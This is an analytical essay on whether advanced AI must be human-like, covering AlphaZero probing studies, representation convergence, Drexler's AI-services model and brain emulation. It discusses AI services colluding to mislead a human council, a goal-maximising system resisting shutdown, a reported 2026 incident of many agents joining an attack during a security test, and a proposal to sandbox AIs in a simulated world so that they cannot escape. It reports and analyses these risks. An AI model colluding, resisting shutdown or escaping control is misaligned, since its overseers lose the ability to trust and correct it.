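AlphaZero is least like a person in its motives. Its training rewarded only the result of the game. It has no fear of losing, no pride in winning, and no aims outside the game. Its inputs describe only the board, so it cannot represent the possibility that someone will switch it off.

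AlphaZero's objective within the game also differs from a human player's. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it plays as though its opponent were equally good. A human player may complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake, and often simplifies a winning position to finish the game safely. AlphaZero's training included no bonus for finishing quickly, and it sometimes takes a slow route to a win.

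The architecture is also unlike a person's. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute, far more than anyone could consider. Stockfish searched 70 million a second, and Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's more selective search "arguably" more human-like than Stockfish's. That comparison is fair, but AlphaZero's search is still far from a human player's.

Many of AlphaZero's chess moves look familiar. During training it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often, and it used them frequently. It may have come to understand chess partly as people do, or it may only have found the same good moves in a different way. Its moves are its only outward behaviour, so telling which is true requires looking inside the network.

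### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took 100,000 games from a database of human chess and recorded the network's internal activity for positions in them. They then fitted simple formulas, called probes, each of which estimates the value of one human concept from the activity in one layer. The concepts included the functions that Stockfish uses to score features such as king safety and mobility, along with 116 that the team programmed, such as forks and pins. For concepts that come in degrees, the team trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 new ones. They did this for every layer, using snapshots of the network from different points in its training.

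They scored the probes by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, $r^2$ passed 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. The same kind of probe predicted very poorly from early snapshots, so the later accuracy reflects something the network had learned. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's replies before the search begins.

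Another test used the number of each type of piece on each side to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. After about 128,000 training steps, the weight of each piece in this prediction settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. AlphaZero learned the importance of material first, then king safety, threats and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, noticed much the same order in sample games between successive snapshots of AlphaZero in training, before he had seen the measurements.

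The probes never found some concepts, especially ones about pawns, and they could find only what the researchers thought to look for. Freire and colleagues' caution applies here too, since a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. Schut and colleagues later found some evidence of such use. They pushed the network's activity in the direction their method had found for a strategic theme from a standard set of chess puzzles, then tested the network on puzzles about that theme. Where the method had located the theme accurately, the network solved more of the puzzles.

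However, AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 4.32 means that all twenty possible first moves are equally likely and 0 means that everyone plays the same one. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits and fell to about 3. Human play rose from 0.33 bits in the recorded games before 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn first, to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century.

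Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two good replies on the third move, and chess theory holds that they differ little in quality. When the team trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights, two of the networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. Learners with the same rules and design can therefore settle on different habits when several are about equally good, but not on habits that lose games, such as valuing a pawn above a queen.

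### Ideas that were new to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, the reverse of what McGrath and colleagues had found. They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. The two sets were about equally varied on the board, but in a late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions produced activity with 8,269 independent dimensions, against 7,857 for the human positions. The difference is only about 5%, and the team treats it as a hint that AlphaZero might have some new ideas.

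To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the two. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero using example positions, a test that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because directions found in human games described them about as well as directions found in AlphaZero's games.

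Four grandmasters, including Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen over all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
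| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per stage for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, with the fourth player solving one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the last stage or from getting used to the format.

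The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural developing move, while AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a pawn could immediately chase it away. But the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. In other comments, players described AlphaZero's plans as "not natural". The concepts often involved familiar factors, such as space and piece activity, but AlphaZero gave these more weight than people do and gave less to material.

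The study shows that a program can use ideas that are new to the best human players, and that these players can sometimes learn them. It doesn't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas, because the puzzles used only concepts that had already passed a test of how easily they could be taught, though the pupil in that test was a network.

### Why different minds might share ideas

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had given a reason to expect such overlap three decades earlier. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could talk to aliens because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals to manage them. For example, a scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations. A mind that did not group the features into objects would never meet the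 same combination twice, so it could not learn from experience.

His other argument, which he called sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once began listing all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. Every one that did anything interesting did the same kind of counting. Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. Anyone who decides that 139 and 145 are the same number has to accept that 6 equals 0, and then that 4 plus 5 equals 3, which makes the system useless for counting things. A mind that searches through simple ideas first will therefore probably find ordinary arithmetic long before any alternative.

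Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. AlphaZero's training fits this view quite well. It found the values of the pieces, which have no good alternative, but different training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, which has two good ones. AlphaZero can't be used to test his claim about objects, because it never had to discover that the board contains them. Its programmers gave it a separate input for each type of piece.

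AlphaZero is also evidence against one item on Minsky's list of what intelligence needs, because it plays superbly without the self-awareness a problem-solver would use to look after its own welfare. Minsky could fairly reply that nothing on a chessboard can damage the computer, whereas a machine on Mercury would need to keep itself in working order.

### Do large networks agree with one another?

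The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, extends the argument from chess to the whole world. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Two networks' representations match if they arrange the same inputs in the same way. For instance, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on captions might both put cats near dogs and far from bridges. Huh and colleagues found that representations matched more closely as networks became more capable.

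Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. First, networks with longer lists of numbers get higher scores on many similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so bigger networks look more alike just because they are bigger.

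Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and then measure the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows what scores luck alone produces. They take a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed at most about 5% of the time and rescale the real score $s$ as

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a maximum of 1 and a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.14. When they report the best match between layers, they also take the best match in each shuffled set, which corrects for the number of attempts.

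They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with their texts. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the two networks increasingly matched in which inputs were close together, but not in the distances, even between neighbours. Similarly, a metro map shows which stations are next to each other but not how far apart they are.

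Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one. It is weaker because networks can share neighbours without matching in other ways. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the original hypothesis for claiming very strong agreement on evidence of a much weaker kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says that the contrast between strong local agreement and weak overall similarity still needs interpretation.

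Even the local agreement may not support Minsky. All these models learned from text people wrote and pictures they took, so they may agree because they share a human source, even if the world doesn't force everyone towards the same concepts. AlphaZero avoids this problem, but it learned only a game on 64 squares with rules that people invented. A better test would compare networks that learned about the physical world from instruments, with as little human selection of the data as possible.

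These studies also compare machines with other machines. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

### Shared concepts and separate aims

If strong convergence is real, any highly capable AI would share some human concepts, whatever data it learned from. That would support the broadest version of the claim that advanced AI must be human-like. It would also give people a better chance of working out what such an AI was planning.

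Such an AI would not necessarily have human motives. AlphaZero's network contains information about the safety of the king, but the program calculates danger to the king without the alarm a human player may feel. If DeepMind had given +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same procedure would have trained a program to get itself checkmated. That program would still need information about which pieces attack which, but would use it for the opposite purpose, which fits the orthogonality thesis. The pressure Minsky describes comes from the structure of problems, and it favours concepts that are useful for many goals without favouring any particular final goal.

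Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero can only play board games, so it does not refute the claim that *advanced* AI must have human motives. It learned so well partly because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, and because it could lose millions of games without doing any damage. Engineers have no such rules for a mine on Mercury. To train an AI for planetary engineering in the same way, they would need a simulation accurate enough for skills learned in it to work on real rock, including when machinery broke down in ways nobody had thought to simulate.

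## AI services: capability without a single mind

AlphaZero could play three games because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks general capability could arise similarly, from many systems that each do a limited job. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

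A service is a system that performs a task for a client, such as translating a letter or designing a turbine blade. The collection as a whole is general because some of the services develop new ones. If a client asks for something that no existing service can do, the development services work out what the client means, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. No single system has to do everything or hold a long-term goal. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the C for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI.

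Drexler argues that AI is heading this way, starting from the assumption that advances in AI will gradually automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will automate that too, and each improvement will speed up the next. He places this loop in the research process, where one set of stable systems builds another, whereas other writers had imagined it inside one machine that keeps rewriting itself.

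Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and still limited. An AI translator would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry better than any person does, but each job ends once it has translated the text. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described agents as useful products of the technology rather than its centre.

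### Unconditional anthropomorphism

Drexler accuses AI safety researchers of "unconditional anthropomorphism", meaning the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. Even someone who imagines an AI without human feelings such as pride or jealousy can make this assumption, by picturing the AI as a single creature that has its own aims and defends itself.

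Animals are like that for reasons that don't apply to software. Every animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce. It has one body, so it sees the world from one place and carries out one sequence of actions. An AI system can run in a thousand places at once, stop for a month and start again from a file. *Reframing Superintelligence* sets out the contrast at greater length, and these are the main points:

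| | Animals | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|
| How a new one begins | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| Basis for learning | Its own experience | Pooled data from many sources |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for a purpose |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
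| Pursuing aims in the world | Necessary | Optional |

Drexler says "optional" rather than "absent" in the last three rows. Developers could build an AI with all the features of an animal, and he expects some may.

Drexler returned to the subject in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026 for his newsletter, AI Prospects. Training normally rewards performance on tasks, not the system's own survival. He therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its abilities when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness.

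The comparison is less reassuring than Drexler intends, because dogs still have plenty of drives. But breeders started with wolves, which already had drives, while AI developers start with random weights. Drexler does allow that AI can acquire human drives from text. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and often want power, and can reproduce those patterns when something in the context prompts them.

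A speech by the historian Yuval Noah Harari is an example of the kind of reasoning Drexler has in mind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Harari told the World Economic Forum that evolution has shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Even if that were true of animals, it would apply to an AI only if the AI wanted to survive. Harari said that AI agents had shown in the past four years that they can acquire a will to survive. That separate claim needs evidence from AI rather than from evolution.

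Drexler points out that rational-agent models began as idealised models of people, but they could still fit machines, since a model can fit something its inventors never considered. His argument about what the models imply is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some number, called utility. A competent AI, such as a translator, could meet these conditions perfectly without trying to maximise anything about the future of the world. Even a system that never acts meets them, as does one that acts only once.

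Drexler accepts that the instrumental convergence argument applies to systems that persistently pursue open-ended goals, but denies that highly capable systems must have such goals. He adds that a single workable design that stays under control would refute the claim that *all* sufficiently capable AIs become dangerous agents. This argument is sound, but it leaves open how often developers will choose such a design.

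### A planet divided into work orders

Drexler says that responsive agency can scale up to "civilizational megaprojects". The smaller version of the Mercury project, which turns about a thousandth of the planet into foil collectors, is a good test case. The arrangement below is invented, but it follows the division of roles in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of his newsletter essays. In that scheme, competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other systems, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and monitoring systems check the results.

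| Service | A typical task | When the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Propose next year's programme, in competition with two other planners | It submits the plan |
| Design | Design a launcher within limits on mass and power | The design passes review |
| Simulation | Predict how the launcher will behave and how it might fail | It delivers the forecast |
| Mining | Dig out one block of 3.3 trillion kg with a fixed allowance of power | The block is gone or the allowance runs out |
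| Transport | Send the material from one block to a given orbit | The material arrives |
| Inspection | Look for faults in finished work | It reports to the client |

Suppose the client is a council of governments that wants the energy. The council sets the goal, decides how much of Mercury to use, and forbids any arrangement of collectors that would shade the Earth.

The project needs to move $3.3\times10^{20}$ kg, which makes 100 million blocks. If a human reviewer spent an hour approving each one, and the work were spread evenly over thirty years, the council would need

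$$\frac{10^{8}\ \text{hours}}{30\times 2{,}000\ \text{hours}}\approx 1{,}700\ \text{full-time reviewers}$$

That is a modest number for a project on this scale, but industry that copies itself doesn't work at a steady pace. If its output doubled every year, half of the blocks would come in the final year. The council would need hardly any reviewers at the start and 25,000 at the end. The temptation to automate the reviewing would therefore be greatest in the final year, when the machinery was also most powerful.

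Some decisions could not wait for the council. A radio signal takes four to twelve minutes to reach Mercury from Earth, so a machine on site would have to deal with a jammed conveyor. *Reframing Superintelligence* separates tactical decisions like this, where speed often matters most, from strategic planning, where quality matters more. The council would make strategic decisions, such as how many launchers to add, when it chose a plan each year.

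The aim that has to last for decades would therefore exist in the council's records and budgets. A planning service would have to consider all thirty years, but its task would end when it submitted a plan. This removes one reason to think that a project this long requires an AI with a long-term goal.

The limits on each task also help with Bostrom's worry about a machine that makes 32 paperclips and then checks them forever. Suppose an inspection service is 99% sure that a launcher is sound, each further check halves the remaining doubt, and a check costs 0.1% of what a bad launcher would cost. The first three checks reduce the expected loss by 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125% of the cost of a bad launcher, so each saves more than it costs. The fourth would save only about 0.06%, so the inspection ends after three. As Drexler puts it, optimising a bounded task means *minimising* the use of resources.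 This works only if training has made the system weigh the resources it uses against the benefit, which is hard to confirm from the written instructions.

### Whether the whole behaves as an agent

Together, the council and its services steer a planet's matter towards a chosen result and correct course when something goes wrong. They are an optimisation process, and in that sense they behave collectively as an agent, much as a space agency does. Drexler makes the comparison with missions to the Moon, which succeed although no one person understands everything and no single agent controls the work.

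A space agency is nevertheless quite unlike a paperclip maximiser. Its parts can disagree in ways that no single consistent agent could. Suppose three services rank launcher designs A, B and C. On cost the order is A, B, C, on speed it is B, C, A, and on safety it is C, A, B. Each ranking is perfectly consistent. In a majority vote, however, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the group were maximising a utility $u$, that would require

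$$u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$$

which is impossible. A system made of rational agents therefore need not maximise anything. Drexler adds that a client can consult one member of a group without the others, so the council could ask for the safety ranking alone. Somebody still has to pick a launcher, and here it is the council.

The council could also hand the job of approving yearly plans to a program that picks whichever one promises the largest total area of collectors. The miners, designers and inspectors would keep the same short tasks and allowances, but the system as a whole would now be maximising collector area over decades. As with the paperclip maximiser, shading the Earth and protecting its launchers from people trying to switch them off would serve that goal. If the council keeps the job and refuses to approve the next plan, the project ends when the current tasks run out.

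So dividing the labour does not by itself prevent the whole system from pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Who approves the plans matters far more. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into complex agents, including a single unified agent.

The services in this example do not need human motives or a human-like cognitive architecture, though they would probably share some human concepts. The council supplies the motives. A critic could reasonably say that the example shows only that AI can do planetary engineering *for* people, and that something in the system still has to want the result. But if a program could replace the council, even that role would not require human motives.

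### Why people might build agents anyway

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains Drexler's case for separate systems by analogy with evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas people built cars, cranes and guns. The reviewer saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go, and thought people probably never would. This forecast has held up poorly on breadth, because one language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well, though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

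Drexler has since put less weight on narrow ability. He now says that work can be divided into separate roles without limiting what each system can do, so one very capable model could in principle fill every role. This makes the proposal easier to reconcile with current AI, but it loses much of the safety of having a mining system that knows only about mining.

A unified agent might also work better, because a service may leave out something useful each time it hands work to another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that agency is a core part of how AI becomes more intelligent, because learning through action has produced so much progress in games, driving and programming. Drexler replies that the acting and the learning can be separate. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights using experience from many copies, and the trained system then acts without learning. AlphaZero,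 for example, learned without any player that persisted from one game to the next. Drexler also defends dividing work between services, arguing that specialisation helps systems learn different skills and that all complex work involves a division of labour. He may be right about factories and space programmes, but people work in teams partly because one person can't know everything, and that reason is weaker for a large model.

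Customers may prefer agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, gives three reasons to expect them: agents are useful, the available techniques may favour them, and sophisticated systems may become agents as a by-product. Someone who only wants to get rich, for instance, might prefer a system that earns money on its own to one that regularly asks for decisions. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI* (2022) tries to reconcile this with Drexler's view. It treats software as more of an agent the broader and longer-term its goals are, and takes up the suggestion that intelligence and agency are independent, with intelligence harder to achieve. If so, Drexler is right that capability doesn't bring long-term goals with it, but people with capable services could add such goals fairly easily.

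Drexler answers that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and that senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. This is convincing for a council deciding what to do with Mercury, but less so for a small company that buys an agent because it can't afford to hire someone to read the options.

Even if people keep the final decision, the services might act together against them. The council depends on plans that it can't fully check, so planners and inspectors that shared an improper aim could mislead it. Drexler thinks that developers can prevent this by giving systems opposing roles, training them differently and limiting what they can say to one another. A reader of *The Open Agency Model*, his 2023 version of the proposal, replied that collusion is possible but not guaranteed, and that developers could give a single agent a budget and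 a deadline too. Both points seem fair. Developers also have a commercial reason to use copies of one model for every role, since this is cheaper than training several models, but the copies might all miss the same fault even without colluding.

AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* challenges the argument from evolution by predicting that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour "selfish" ones that are good at getting themselves reproduced. The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance, and differences in reproductive success. AI systems meet them because they vary, developers base new versions on old ones, and some versions spread further than others. Drexler agrees that selection is at work but says that it favours whatever pleases people, which he considers dangerous in its own way. The two accounts overlap, because an assistant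 that users can't bear to give up would spread without any wish to survive, whether or not it was good for them.

### Services and agents in 2026

AI laboratories in 2026 sell agents that can work on one assignment for hours, and they also run many agents together. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with foreseeing part of this before ChatGPT. Clark writes that Drexler realised people would first encounter truly powerful AI as many interacting services, not one inscrutable independent agent. Drexler argues similarly in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems made of several components have become dominant and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks instead of pursuing their own goals. He had already suggested in *AI Prospects* in June 2025 that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised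 role.

The products fit his description in several ways. People give the agents their assignments, the assignments end, and developers can start or delete copies as needed. The models still learn mostly in training, before anyone uses them. Laboratories can sell an agent without rewarding it for staying in existence.

But Drexler's description fits almost any agent that has a deadline, so it is hard to find evidence against it. A reader of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* complained that Drexler's slogan, that intelligence is a resource and not an entity, doesn't connect with his claim that superintelligent AIs needn't be agents. The reader is right, because people can use a resource to build an entity. The measure from *Agenty AGI* is more informative. Today's agents can work in many fields, but their assignments last hours or days, whereas the Mercury project takes decades. Companies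 are working to lengthen these assignments, and each increase brings the product closer to the agent that Drexler considers unnecessary.

There is also some evidence against his reply about collusion. In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents joined in an attack on another company. His design calls for more separation than those agents had, so the incident doesn't refute it, but it does show that running many agents on limited tasks is not the same as building the structure he recommends.

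Drexler's proposal strongly supports the view that advanced AI need not be human-like, at least in its motives and architecture. It describes a way to do the work of a planetary engineer with parts that resemble machines people already build. It also makes AI without human motives look more likely to gain that ability than the paperclip maximiser did, because customers might pay for every step towards it. However, it offers little support for ata's 2010 prediction that an AI would take the world apart for its own purposes, since under Drexler's arrangement the purposes would be human ones as long as people kept choosing the plans.

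## Brain emulation and brain-like AI: the most human-like route

An AI made by copying a human brain would resemble people in all four respects. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, so an emulated engineer would talk, think and want things much as the original did.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

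### From tissue to program

To emulate a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or a microscope that shows active cells glowing. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This gives a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers then write equations for the neurons, use the recordings to set the equations' parameters, and simulate the connected neurons together, ideally inside a simulated body.

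No one has completed all these steps for any animal. The table shows progress so far, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | Best running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About half, for a few minutes | Basic crawling |
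| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 167,000, with the nerve cord | Whole central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | All 86 billion, with guessed wiring |

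The fly map is the newest. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese press report, three institutions spent ten years making it, with 44 person-years of work going into correcting the software's tracing, and it appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals now. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. He expects software to take over nearly all the correcting soon. New methods that swell the tissue also let ordinary microscopes do work that once needed electron microscopes.

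A wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs, such as the strength of each connection. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how Shiu and colleagues got round this in 2024 with a very simple model of the fly brain. In models of this kind, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ drifts back towards a resting value $V_0$ and changes when connected neurons fire:

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt}=V_0-V_i+w\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

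Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of connections from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, $s_j$ is the firing of neuron $j$, and $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage settles. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. If the threshold were 7 millivolts above rest and each active connection added 0.3 millivolts, a neuron would fire once about 24 connections were active at nearly the same moment. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings and adjusted a single overall connection strength, $w$, by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread in a way that roughly matched recordings of real flies feeding. But most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model could not learn or fly.

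Lifelike movement is weaker evidence of a good model than it looks. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The same doubt applies to several fly demonstrations from 2026. In March, Eon Systems claimed to have joined a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the part connecting the two. After the new map appeared in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of one admitted that his fly had been overtrained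 on a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

The largest attempt at human scale is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It included all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI), and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation shows that a computer can run that many simple neurons, but it doesn't reproduce anyone's thinking.

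Learning may be the hardest part to emulate. Most models keep their connections fixed, while a real brain strengthens, weakens and replaces them over hours and weeks. Researchers can't easily measure these changes, because photographing the connections in detail destroys the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on LessWrong, argues that if the rules for these changes were slightly wrong, an emulation's emotions and personality might slowly drift from the original person's, much as long-term drug use can change people. An emulation could therefore begin with human motives and lose them, which would matter far more in a thirty-year project than in a five-minute test.

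### Which comes first

Schons thinks that if small-brain emulation succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the date for human emulation could be 20 to 50 years too early. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human mind rather than a copy of any one person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise puts human emulation a few decades away.

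The LessWrong memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so emulation is unlikely to come first. It estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Faster thinking would not eliminate the weeks of chemical treatment or the need to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain.

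The forecast depends heavily on the writer's view of AI, but current spending supports the predicted order. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the memo puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. The order could reverse if AI development halted for a long time, or if a government spent as much on brain emulation as companies spend on chips. Otherwise, the most human-like kind of advanced AI will probably arrive after other kinds.

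### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what might happen if emulation came first. He assumes that companies can scan people and cheaply run the resulting emulations, which he calls "ems". Ems have human personalities and feelings. They fall in love, take pride in their work and worry about status. But an employer can copy a good em as often as it likes, so competition between copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they use.

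Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. In his scenario, a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Many ems exist only to do one task, then end or retire. Ordinary people live outside this economy, mainly on their investments. Selecting ems for hard work would shift their average character, but within the range already found in people.

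Such a workforce could take on the job of reshaping Mercury. Each em would have whatever abilities human engineers bring to long projects, including coping with surprises, and ems could form organisations as people do. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and ten years of work at that level would be 4 million person-years. A million ems running a thousand times faster than humans would do that much thinking in about a day and a half.

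The digging would not speed up to match. The Mercury plan allows five years between excavating rock and having a working collector, which would feel like 5,000 years to an em at that speed. The employer could pause the em or run it slowly. It could also prevent boredom by starting a freshly rested copy for each repair, with no memory of the earlier ones. An economy that doubled every month would still run into the heat limit.

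Hanson's scenario requires much better computers than those of 2026. The memo estimates that running one emulation at normal human speed would take about 20,000 high-end GPUs, mainly to store the state of all the connections. This estimate relies on appendices written mostly by a language model. The memo forecasts 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else. At 700 watts per chip, each emulation would draw 14 megawatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows something far more efficient, but nobody knows how to build it.

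With that hardware, people could take a planet apart for familiar reasons such as money, rivalry or a wish to settle the stars. Their human motives would not necessarily protect the Earth. Governments have flooded inhabited valleys to build dams, though they didn't hate the people who lived there. Ems would also have less reason than other people to value daylight, because they would need electricity rather than crops. The power to remake planets is therefore not evidence that a mind is unlike a human one.

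### Brain-like without being a copy

Jacob Cannell, who posted as jacob_cannell in the 2010 exchange, thought that AI could resemble the brain without copying any particular person's. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010), he proposed raising a community of brain-inspired AIs in a simulated world, where they would grow up believing they were human. They wouldn't try to escape, because they wouldn't know their world was simulated. The operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to the AIs' inner speech. The operators might even play God by performing miracles, giving commandments and promising heaven for good behaviour.

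Commenters criticized the plan. One pointed out that many humans are not friendly to other humans, and another accused Cannell of "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". A third compared the plan to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant and manipulative adult. Cannell replied that the adult knows the children exist, whereas his AIs would receive no messages from outside and so would have nobody to manipulate. This is a good answer as long as the AIs remain ignorant, but keeping them ignorant would require a simulated world without a single revealing flaw. Cannell also said he meant the simulation to be one safeguard among several.

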